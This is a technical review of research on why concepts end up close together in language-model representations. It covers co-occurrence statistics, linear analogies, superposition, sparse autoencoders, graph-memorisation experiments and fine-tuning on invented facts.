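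Whether co-occurrence itself brings two words' vectors together depends on whether the model has one table of vectors or two. Suppose that M is 1 for coffee with pour and for tea with pour, and that every other entry is 0, including the one for coffee with tea. With one table, coffee, tea and pour all get vectors in the same direction. With two tables, coffee and tea still have a cosine of 1, because they share a context, but the input vector of pour is perpendicular to both. The link between coffee and pour appears only between the input vector of coffee and the output vector of pour. The two-table result comes from *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) and assumes a particular starting point for training. Without that assumption, the cosines would be undetermined, as in the recommendation models that Steck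 and colleagues studied.

This is why sentences that link joy to vermilion might hardly move the two input vectors closer. But the sentences do give the two words a few shared neighbours, because any other word in them, such as "colour", is a neighbour of both.

A model with few dimensions may also drop a strong link between two words while keeping a weak theme shared by many, because the theme can have a much larger eigenvalue. Raising a single pair's entry in M from 0 to its maximum adds a pattern with an eigenvalue of at most 2, whereas 500 words all linked to one another with an M of only 0.1 form a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.1 × 500 = 50. The model also learns the theme sooner, because the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. In the Wikipedia vectors of Karkada, Simon and colleagues, the three strongest patterns corresponded to biography,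 government and geography, while the hundredth had no recognisable subject.

### Why concepts become directions

A similar calculation explains why the step from king to queen resembles the step from man to woman. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), each word has yes-or-no attributes, such as male and royal, which determine how often it occurs with other words. For example, the chance rate at which two words occur together might be multiplied by 1.5 for each attribute on which they agree and by 0.5 for each on which they differ. King and queen agree on royalty and differ in gender, so they would occur together 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as often as chance.

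The logarithm in PMI turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. Each attribute can then have a coordinate of its own:

| Word | Gender | Royalty |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| queen | -0.74 | 0.74 |
| man | 0.74 | -0.74 |
| woman | -0.74 | -0.74 |

The dot products of these vectors reproduce the PMI of every pair, apart from a constant that is the same for all pairs. King minus queen and man minus woman are both (1.48, 0). With real words, such differences match less exactly. Karkada, Simon and colleagues examined pairs such as went and going and found that a few strong patterns supplied most of the direction the pairs share. Adding dimensions strengthened this direction at first and later added mostly noise.

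In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for models that predict the next token. In their theory, a text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The dot product of the hidden state with u(king) − u(queen) is the logarithm of the ratio of king's probability to queen's. If the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, then u(king) − u(queen) and u(man) − u(woman) have the same dot product with the hidden state of each such context. The two vectors can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to all those hidden states.

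Real contexts rarely have such constant odds, so Jiang and colleagues added a second argument. When a text settles gender, the word of the wrong gender should have a probability of zero, which no finite difference in scores can achieve. Training therefore keeps lengthening the difference between the vectors for king and queen. For a simplified loss with fixed hidden states, they proved that gradient descent, the usual method of training, turns all such differences towards the same direction. Linear directions also emerged when they trained models on artificial data that fitted their assumptions, and some of the theory's predictions held in LLaMA-2.

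Neither theory predicts that unrelated concepts will end up close. In the first, each attribute has its own coordinate, perpendicular to the others, and in the second, independent concepts become almost perpendicular. If joy and vermilion do end up close, either the training text links them or the model has too few dimensions to keep them apart.

### Circles of months and maps of states

Some concepts, such as the time of year, can take more than two values. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues start by observing that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the time between them. They call this translation symmetry. For example, March and April occur together about as often, relative to chance, as September and October.

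The four seasons show how the symmetry produces a circle. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and -0.4 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the two strongest patterns are (1, 0, -1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, -1), each with an eigenvalue of 1.4. Apart from a common scale, the coordinates are (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (-1, 0) for autumn and (0, -1) for winter, which lie on a circle in calendar order. With twelve months, the patterns are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves forms the circle, and faster waves add ripples to it.

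Years have no such cycle, and their vectors form an open curve. It has kinks at the two world wars, which are the subject of unusually many Wikipedia articles. The theory also applies to places. Earlier researchers had used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from language models' hidden states. If nearby places occur together more often than distant ones, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, and a linear probe can combine them into coordinates. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues calculated these patterns for the 48 contiguous US states from the distances between the states' centres. They found similar patterns in word vectors and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

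They then tested what happens to the months without direct evidence of how often they occur together. In a matrix for the 25,000 most frequent words of Wikipedia, they set all 144 month–month entries to the level expected by chance, left the other entries unchanged, and computed new vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors closely matched the erased entries. The researchers edited the matrix rather than the text, although the paper's summary describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. They did not repeat the test for years or states.

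The months keep their places because many other words also depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more often with August. The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit affects only 144 entries. With 1,000 seasonal words, the wave depends on a million entries, and the edit changes about 0.014% of them. Even ten well-chosen seasonal words were enough to recover the circle from a matrix containing only those words and the months. The number words "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, did not recover it.

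The reconstruction depends on compression. If the vectors had as many dimensions as there are words, they would reproduce the matrix exactly, with the erased entries still erased. With fewer dimensions, the vectors for January and February have to reflect what the two words share with thousands of others, which places them close together even if they never occur together. By the same reasoning, two concepts that never share a sentence can become close if enough other words connect them. Adding or deleting sentences about a well-connected pair should have little effect on how close they are.

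### Hierarchies

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extended the approach to categories. They used WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. The distance between two words is the number of steps between them in this tree. On Wikipedia, the average M falls roughly exponentially with distance:

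M ≈ 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance)

Take flower, tree, bird and fish. Flower and tree are two steps apart, via plant, and so are bird and fish, via animal. Any other two of the four words are four steps apart, via organism. The formula gives an M of 1.967 for each word with itself, 0.166 at two steps and 0.014 at four. The patterns are then:

| Pattern | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
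| All alike | + | + | + | + | 2.16 |
| Plants against animals | + | + | − | − | 2.11 |
| Flower against tree | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1.80 |

The broad division has a larger eigenvalue than the fine ones. Nava and Wyart proved that this holds for regular trees of any depth, as long as M is positive and falls with distance. Closeness again depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With all four patterns, flower and tree have a cosine of 0.166/1.967, or about 0.08. A model that keeps only the first two patterns gives flower and tree the same vector, so their cosine is 1, while flower and bird stay almost perpendicular at 0.01.

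To check the prediction, Nava and Wyart drew thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet, leaving out words whose meaning was ambiguous within their selection. For each tree, they compared the predicted patterns with those in word vectors and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B. Both sets of vectors matched the prediction better than vectors shuffled among the words. The word-vector result is weaker evidence because the researchers computed those vectors from M instead of training them. It shows that real counts resemble the idealised tree, whereas Gemma learned its unembeddings by predicting text.

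### Does hierarchy need a functional explanation?

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch had earlier explained the geometry of hierarchies by requiring that adding a concept's vector to a hidden state change only that concept. Moving from bird to fish should change which animal the model writes about, but not whether it writes about an animal. The step from animal to bird should therefore be perpendicular to the vector for animal, and they found that such steps were nearly perpendicular in Gemma's whitened unembeddings.

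Critics reran the analysis with categories made of random, unrelated words and found the same right angles, which are expected in a space with so many dimensions. Joy and sadness were also perpendicular in their plots, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

Nested categories can produce right angles for another reason. Suppose that 100 words have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that ten of them form a subcategory. Let p be the average of all 100 vectors and c the average of the ten. Then c · p and p · p are both 1/100, so (c − p) · p is exactly zero. This is true for any choice of words, as long as the larger set contains the smaller. Replacing p with the average of 100 other words changes the cosine between c − p and p from zero to -0.30, so a comparison with randomly chosen parents would seem to confirm the theory even if the categories were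 meaningless.

Park and his co-authors replied with stricter controls. They confirmed that shuffled words give right angles when one set contains the other. They then estimated the parent and child vectors from separately drawn samples, each with 70% of the category's words. The real categories still gave right angles, but the shuffled words no longer did. The objection therefore undermines the original evidence but does not explain the later result.

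Nava and Wyart offer a different explanation for what remains, which is that word co-occurrence is enough to produce it. They applied the 70% procedure to vectors calculated from the exponential formula alone, without a language model, and the steps from parent to child were again almost perpendicular to the parent. So the right angles do not show that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchy, though they could still be useful to the model. The result also does not prove that Gemma acquired them from co-occurrence. A direct test would be to change how often the words occur together in the training text and then train a model on it.

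### From word vectors to transformers

The theory fits a language model's embedding and unembedding tables better than the hidden states between them. When Nava and Wyart repeated their test on hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, these matched the predicted hierarchy better than shuffled vectors did, but much less closely than the unembeddings did. They gave the models single words without a sentence, so it is unclear how much natural context would have improved the match.

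Context matters most for ambiguous words. In experiments by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, the vector for May was off the circle formed by the other months, because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma 2 2B, it stayed off the circle at every layer when the prompt was just "May". When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded over successive layers. A theory with one fixed vector per word cannot describe that change. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) makes the broader point that most accounts of concept geometry treat concepts as static objects.

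Transformers also have sources of closeness that the theory doesn't cover. In Gemma 2 2B, the hidden states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar because the model splits years into digits and the researchers measured the hidden state at the last digit, which is the same in all three. Someone looking only at the cosine similarities might conclude that the model had learned a historical connection between those years.

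There is still reason to expect part of the theory to apply to language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues cite studies in which transformers learn correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex ones, so later learning may build on a geometry that these pairwise correlations have already shaped. Early in training, the formulas that Im and colleagues derived for a simplified transformer also depend on simple counts. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traces concepts to the principal components of the training data's statistics, much as the word2vec theory does, but for models that predict the next token.

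The theory applies less easily to fine-tuning. In the worked example, the 100 new windows are part of a corpus of a million, most of which don't contain the two words together. But researchers usually fine-tune a model on the new texts alone, after the rest of its training. If every window in those texts contains both joy and vermilion, then P(x, y), P(x) and P(y) are all 1 and the PMI within the set is 0, as if the words had no connection. The model would still learn to write vermilion after joy, because each training step raises the probability of the token that comes next in the text, regardless of how often the two words occur together.

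## Theory: what happens when a model has more concepts than dimensions

A space can hold only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and language models need far more. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of Llama 3 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and whose vocabulary has more than 128,000 tokens. When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, some of the features' directions have to overlap. Two concepts can therefore end up close even if nothing in the training text links them.

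### Two features in one number

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data to find out when superposition arises. Each input x is a list of feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written w(i), is the direction of feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. Training minimises the squared differences between x and x′, with more weight on the features the researchers chose to make important.

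Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Suppose joy adds 1 to the number and vermilion subtracts 1:

| Present | Stored number h | Reading for joy, ReLU(h) | Reading for vermilion, ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| joy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| vermilion | -1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

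The readings are wrong only when both features are present. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. If the number were reserved for joy, the reading for vermilion would be wrong once in 100 inputs. Sharing the number works only because of the ReLU. At this frequency, the ReLU readings explain 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear probe explains only half, however rare the features are, so a linear probe can do badly on a feature that the ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

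Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

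In a pentagon of vectors of length 1, a feature with value 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and -0.81 for each of the other two. This effect of one feature on the readings of others is called interference. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of -0.31 removes the positive ones but also reduces the correct reading to 0.69. The vectors in the trained networks are slightly longer, which compensates for this reduction. This filtering works only if few features are present at once. For example, three vectors in a plane at 120° to one another add up to zero, so an input with all three features at equal strength gives the same result as an input with no features.

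### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the features

In a toy network, researchers know the features and can inspect their directions. In a language model, they have only the hidden states. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to work backwards from these to the features. It converts each hidden state h into a longer list z and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

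Each column of D is a candidate feature direction of length 1, and the corresponding number in z, called a latent, says how much of that direction to add. The matrix U determines which latents respond to a hidden state, and b and c are offsets. Training adjusts all four to make ĥ close to h while keeping most of z at zero. One way to achieve this is to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ z(i)

where λ sets how heavily the sum of the latents counts. The penalty matters because overlapping directions allow many descriptions of the same hidden state. With the three directions at 120°, twice the first is the same vector as three times the first plus the second plus the third. The latents sum to 2 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first.

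It can also favour merging two features. Suppose joy and vermilion have perpendicular directions of length 1 but always occur together. The values of two separate latents would sum to 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them would have a value of only 1.41. The SAE might then have one "joyful vermilion" latent even though the model stores two features.

Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right directions. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any column of D. A third design recovered 99.9% of the directions from the same kind of data. A later section covers what SAEs have found in real language models.

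### When interference helps

In the basic toy models, features occur independently, unlike words in real text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore trained the same kind of network on real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out function words such as prepositions. They cut the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and represented each block as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, which recorded the words it contained but not their order or how often each appeared. They trained the network on about 1.6 million blocks. It had to compress each list into a much shorter vector, in some experiments with only 200 numbers, and then rebuild the list from that vector.

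The reading for word i has two parts besides the bias:

x′(i) = ReLU( |w(i)|² x(i) + Σ (w(i) · w(j)) x(j) + b(i) )

The first term is the signal from the word itself. The sum over all other words j is the interference. Interference is noise if the other words carry no information about word i, but it can supply part of the right answer if they tend to occur with word i.

If joy and vermilion always occur together, the network with a single number, h, can represent both by letting each add 0.71 to h. When both are present, h is 1.41 and the reading for vermilion is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, half of it signal and half interference from joy. When only one is present, both readings are 0.5, and the total squared error is 0.5. With opposite directions, the error is 2 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Without biases, pointing the same way is therefore better than pointing opposite ways if the words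 occur together more than a quarter as often as one occurs without the other.

Sharing a direction also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of two vectors that share a direction add up to 1, compared with 2 for vectors in opposite directions. In general, filtering out interference takes a vector of length about 1 for every word, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000 for the whole vocabulary. A network that stores only the m strongest patterns of co-occurrence needs a total of m. Prieto and colleagues infer that tight compression should favour storing only the strongest patterns, and so should weight decay, a common training rule that steadily shrinks all weights.

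Their results fit this. With 200 dimensions, the words formed visible clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker, but weight decay brought them back. The months formed a circle in calendar order, for the same reason they did in the previous section's word vectors. A linear decoder applied to the compressed vectors explained 98% of the variance in the months, although no two months were perpendicular.

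When "Christmas" was the only word in a block, the network reconstructed its value as only 0.2 instead of 1. Adding "December" or "day" raised that value, and interference from other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test blocks that contained "Christmas". The twelve months point in directions all around the circle, so their contributions almost cancel if a block mentions them all. When words that usually appear with "Christmas" occur without it, the negative bias and the ReLU keep its value low. "Beatles" depended even more on context. Its reconstruction was close to useless when the word stood alone, but across real blocks the network explained more than half of its variance because related words, such as the band members' surnames, contributed to the reconstruction.

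Not all words worked this way. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 needed the ReLU. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the months became perpendicular to one another, while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still lay in order.

Even words that the network reconstructed badly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, clustered with related words. With 200 dimensions, terms from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate regions, but the network's output did not reliably show which words in a region had occurred. Similarly, a rare word such as vermilion could lie close to crimson and scarlet because a model has learned little about it except that it is a colour.

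### When unrelated features overlap

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of overlap structural and distinguishes it from incidental overlap, which only saves space. The paper's example of incidental overlap is marine biology and abstract algebra. These subjects almost never come up together, so a model can use the same dimensions for both and rely on context to tell them apart. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) similarly contrasts random sets of features that share space with features that overlap because their meanings are related. The rest of this section calls the structural explanation "association" and the incidental one "packing".

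Elhage and colleagues controlled which features occurred together and found that this affected how the model arranged them. With four features in two dimensions, the model gave opposite directions to features that never occurred together and perpendicular directions to features that always did. They then trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the members of a set always occurred together. The directions within each set were almost perpendicular. Since 20 directions cannot all be perpendicular in ten dimensions, the overlap had to fall between unconnected features from different sets. Features that occurred together lay side by side only when there were even fewer dimensions per feature, with three pairs of features in two dimensions.

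The number of dimensions partly explains why this seems to contradict the results on Wikipedia, where words that occur together lie close. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve artificial "months" whose co-occurrence followed a yearly cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the months formed a circle with neighbours close together. With six to ten, the circle disappeared, and months that seldom occurred together pointed in opposite directions. With twelve, all the months were perpendicular to one another. Two related concepts can therefore be close in a small network and perpendicular in a larger one trained on the same data.

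Packing adds the least error when two features point in opposite directions, which gives a negative cosine. If they point in similar directions, each produces a positive reading for the other whenever it is present, even if the two never occur together, and only a bias can remove that reading. So packing explains a high positive cosine less easily than a negative one. Common features can be an exception. Shi and colleagues report a calculation by Tom McGrath in which two important, independent features in one dimension can both receive the same positive weight, about 0.71, if they are present often enough.

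In a space with thousands of dimensions, packing requires very little overlap for any one pair. For n directions in m dimensions, the average squared cosine must be at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

When a model represents n features in m dimensions, the smallest possible average squared cosine between them never exceeds 1/m, however large n becomes. In 4,096 dimensions, a million features could have a typical cosine of about ±0.016, the same as random directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that squared overlaps fall in proportion to 1/m in toy networks with strong superposition. The paper also examined the unembeddings of four families of open language models, treating each token as a feature, and the results agreed with the toy network's predictions.

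A cosine of 0.25 between joy and vermilion would be about 16 times that typical size, so evenly spread packing would explain it poorly. But the average overlap can be small even when a few overlaps are large. Elhage and colleagues gave a network 400 features and only 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, it stored about 60 of the features in opposite pairs, with each pair perpendicular to all the others. They suspected that such neat arrangements were partly specific to their toy model.

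A small overlap can still matter if something amplifies it. Stevinson and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an input can make a network misclassify it by pushing many overlapping features in the same direction at once. Some researchers also use superposition to explain why narrow fine-tuning can cause unrelated misbehaviour, which a later section examines.

### Telling association from packing

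Word counts from the training text are a first way to tell association from packing. If joy and vermilion occur together more often than chance predicts, or often appear near the same other words, association is a plausible explanation. If neither is true, packing becomes more likely. Counts alone are not conclusive, because a model with enough dimensions may keep even strongly associated words perpendicular.

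Another check is to retrain the model from a different random start. Stevinson and colleagues did this with networks that used only two dimensions to identify which of seven classes had the most evidence in its favour. The arrangement of the class directions varied between networks when the inputs for different classes were independent, but was nearly the same every time when neighbouring classes in a cycle tended to be active together. With these correlated inputs, attacks designed to fool one network fooled another 98% of the time, compared with 5% for independent inputs. The pattern of overlaps also recurred in image classifiers, with correlations between networks of 0.80 to 0.99. In these classifiers, cats lay closer to dogs than to less similar classes.

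An overlap that appears in only one of several models probably results from packing more features into the model than it has dimensions. An overlap that recurs is harder to interpret, since features that never occur together may receive opposite directions every time. The models compared must also be pretrained separately, because fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model would all inherit its accidental overlaps.

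The effect of the overlap is more direct evidence. Prieto and colleagues compared how well their network read a word alone and in context, and the same comparison could work for any pair of features with known directions. If the network reads vermilion more accurately when joy is also present, their overlap is useful, as it is for "Christmas" and "December". If joy makes the reading worse, or a later step filters out its contribution, that suggests packing. In that case, an ordinary mention of joy should not make the model more likely to write vermilion, although artificially adding a large multiple of the joy direction might.

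Adding dimensions weakens both kinds of overlap, so it is of limited use for telling them apart. Packing concepts together becomes less necessary with more dimensions, and clusters of related words also faded in the larger networks of Prieto and colleagues.

Concepts can also lie close together because the task requires it. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, using 1,000 cities. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network could not learn from co-occurrence which cities were near each other. It still learned their coordinates, and a linear probe explained 98% of the variance in the locations of cities it had not been trained on. Removing the coordinates from the embeddings cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%, while removing everything else left it at 93%.

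### From toy networks to language models

These networks rebuild their input, whereas a language model predicts the next token. They also use the same directions to store and read a feature, while a language model has separate weights for storing and reading and can transform a feature over many layers. A later layer might therefore separate joy from vermilion even if their directions overlap in an earlier one. The bag-of-words data leave out word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are the same input.

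To get closer to real models, Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on WikiText-103, and it too developed semantic clusters and arranged the months in a circle. But its task was to list which words had appeared so far, which still rewards storing co-occurrence more directly than next-token prediction does. They also have no complete mathematical account of when a network exploits interference and when it filters it out, so the theory cannot yet predict which will happen for a given pair of words in a language model.

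The toy networks also learned all their features together, from data whose statistics stayed the same throughout training. Fine-tuning a language model on sentences about joy and vermilion, by contrast, starts from existing directions that already overlap with thousands of others. The toy results do not show whether a few hundred new sentences would rearrange those directions or change only how later layers use them.

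## Experiments with artificial facts and graphs

Two words in ordinary text may be connected in ways that no researcher has noticed, so it is hard to find out why a model has moved them closer together. Some researchers therefore train models on invented facts or graphs, so they know which items the model has seen together. They can then test whether a link between two items spreads to items that never appeared together. Most of these models are transformers that predict the next token, unlike the toy networks in the previous section, which reconstructed their input.

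### A lookup table or a map

A graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models to memorise graphs one edge at a time. In each training example, the model receives a node and has to output a node next to it. The researchers distinguish two ways a model could store the edges.

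Associative memory works like a lookup table. Every node has an arbitrary embedding, roughly perpendicular to all the others, and a separate matrix W records the edges. If Φ(u) is the embedding of node u, the score of node v after node u is

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The score is high for two nodes that share an edge and close to zero for any other pair, but the embeddings alone contain no information about the graph.

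In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves contain the graph, and in the simplest case the score is their dot product:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

The embeddings then form a kind of map in which the distance between two nodes reflects how many steps apart they are in the graph, even if no training example contains both.

Suppose the training data contain only four edges: joy–sunrise, sunrise–vermilion, grief–rain and rain–slate. Keeping the strongest pattern of each chain, as in the theory of word vectors, gives joy and vermilion the vector (0.59, 0) and sunrise the vector (0.84, 0). Grief, rain and slate get the same numbers in the second coordinate. The scores are then:

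| Pair | Steps apart | Lookup table | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy, sunrise | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| joy, vermilion | 2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| joy, slate | not connected | 0 | 0 |

The lookup table is exact and keeps the vectors for joy and vermilion perpendicular, whereas the map is only approximate but gives both the same vector.

### The path-star task

To find out which kind of memory models develop, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead away from a central node. The training data included every edge of the graph, along with path-finding examples for 75% of the paths. In each example, the model was given the node at the end of a path and had to produce the route to it from the centre. The researchers tested the model on the remaining paths, whose edges had all appeared in training but whose two ends had never appeared together.

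The first step away from the centre is the hardest to predict, because every later node is just the next one along the path. A model that relied on a lookup table would have to trace the path backwards from its end, one edge at a time, before writing anything. For paths of six to ten steps, only the complete chain of lookups gives the right answer, so training doesn't reward a partly correct chain. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the time needed to learn such a chain should grow exponentially with its length. In an earlier version of the task, models received a new graph in each prompt and failed even when the graphs were tiny.

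Models that stored the graph in their weights predicted the first step of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, even when the path-finding examples trained them only on that step. On these large graphs, the training data had to include each edge in both directions. Models with embeddings frozen at random values failed to learn the chain of lookups.

The embeddings explain the model's success. The node at the end of a path had a higher cosine similarity with the first node of its own path than with the first nodes of other paths, so the model could find the first step with a single comparison, by choosing the neighbour of the centre closest to the end node. The same pattern appeared in models trained only on edges, so in this setting training on pairs was enough to bring together items that had never appeared together.

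### Why the origin of the map is unclear

The path-finding task can't be the cause, since the map also forms without it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues ruled out simple versions of several other explanations:

- Lack of room: the models' embeddings had about 400 dimensions, and theory suggests that one layer of that width can store roughly 400², or 160,000, associations. On small graphs, the same architectures memorised every edge with frozen embeddings.
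- Speed: on small graphs, a lookup table formed after two training steps, whereas a map took about 100.
- Compactness: for graphs with few edges per node, a lookup table is at most twice as complex as a map, and sometimes no more complex at all.

They found a partial answer in a much simpler network, which has a single table of vectors for both input and output and nothing in between. Its vectors lined up with the strongest eigenvectors of the graph, which carry long-range information. If A is a matrix with a 1 for every edge, A² counts the two-step routes between nodes, A³ counts the three-step routes, and so on. Each multiplication by A scales every eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the strongest eigenvectors increasingly dominate the counts as the routes get longer.

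In earlier theories, networks favoured the strongest patterns because they had too few dimensions or because a penalty kept their weights small. This network had 100 dimensions, more than the graph had nodes, and no such penalty. The researchers have a partial proof of how the network settles on those patterns, but the proof doesn't cover deeper models, in which a map competes with a lookup table. The transformers' maps were also less tidy than the simple network's, and the researchers suspect that transformers combine both kinds of memory.

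Some models produced a zigzag instead, with neighbouring nodes far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. The chain from joy to vermilion shows how this can happen. It has one pattern in which all three words have the same sign and another in which the signs alternate. Adding the alternating pattern as a second coordinate gives joy and vermilion the vector (0.59, 0.59) and sunrise the vector (0.84, -0.84). If a layer between input and output subtracts the product of the second coordinates from the product of the first, the score after joy is 0.50 + 0.50 = 1 for sunrise and 0.35 − 0.35 = 0 for vermilion, as in a lookup table. But the cosine is 1 between joy and vermilion and 0 between joy and sunrise. Like coffee and tea in the two-table model of word vectors, joy and vermilion are close because they share a neighbour, and a mention of one does not make the other more probable.

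### Memorising pairs without a map

Other models have memorised every edge without forming a map that researchers could detect. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained transformers with about 1.6 million parameters on graphs of 60 nodes. All of the models named a correct neighbour more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the number of steps separating two nodes and the distance between their hidden states in the last layer. They did this for models trained on single steps and for models trained on walks of eight nodes:

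| Graph | Single steps | Walks |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Cycle | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Random, three links per node | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Small-world | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The small-world graph is a ring in which each node links to its four nearest neighbours, with about a fifth of the links redirected at random. Reddy and colleagues attribute the differences to symmetry. All the nodes of a cycle play the same role, so the task does not favour one arrangement over another, whereas the redirected links in the small-world graph make nodes distinguishable.

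Shared neighbours offer another possible explanation. In the chains and cycles, the edges ran in one direction, so no two nodes had the same correct answer, and nothing in training favoured similar final hidden states for any two nodes. In the small-world graph, adjacent nodes often share neighbours. Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with edges in both directions, and the ranking of the graphs did not change. However, nodes that share a neighbour in a two-way chain are two steps apart. This favours a zigzag arrangement, which a correlation with distance could miss. The researchers acknowledge that their measures may overlook some kinds of organisation.

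The simplest network of Noroozizadeh and colleagues learned a neat two-dimensional layout for some graphs, including a cycle. Whether a map appears therefore seems to depend on the graph, the architecture and which vectors researchers measure. A model's perfect recall of a pair is weak evidence of where the pair's members lie.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an attribute. Each subject's embedding became a sum of the vectors of its attributes, and a small feedforward network learned to select the attribute that matched the relation. When the researchers gave the subjects suitable new embeddings, the same feedforward network answered questions about entirely new facts without further training, so it had not stored the old ones. If real models work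 this way, the embedding of a person whose favourite colour is vermilion points partly towards vermilion.

### Extending a pairing to new people

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested whether models trained on text that gives some people two attributes will assign both to a person described with only one. For example, the training text might state that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. The researchers then check whether the model outputs that Raul speaks French. In another version, Alice codes in Java instead, and they check whether the model outputs that Raul does too. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model draws on facts from its training rather than from the prompt.

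Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on facts about people with invented names. Each experiment had five pairings, such as five cities each matched with a language. The training texts gave both attributes for 20% of the people and only the first for the other 80%. Four people per pairing could be enough for the models to learn it. One experiment paired cities with their real languages, and another deliberately paired them with the wrong ones. Three more arbitrarily paired countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with music.

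For each person in the 80%, the researchers ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave them, counting the most probable as rank 0. The ten were the five first attributes and the five second ones. The table gives the average rank of the answer that the pairing implies:

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
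|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

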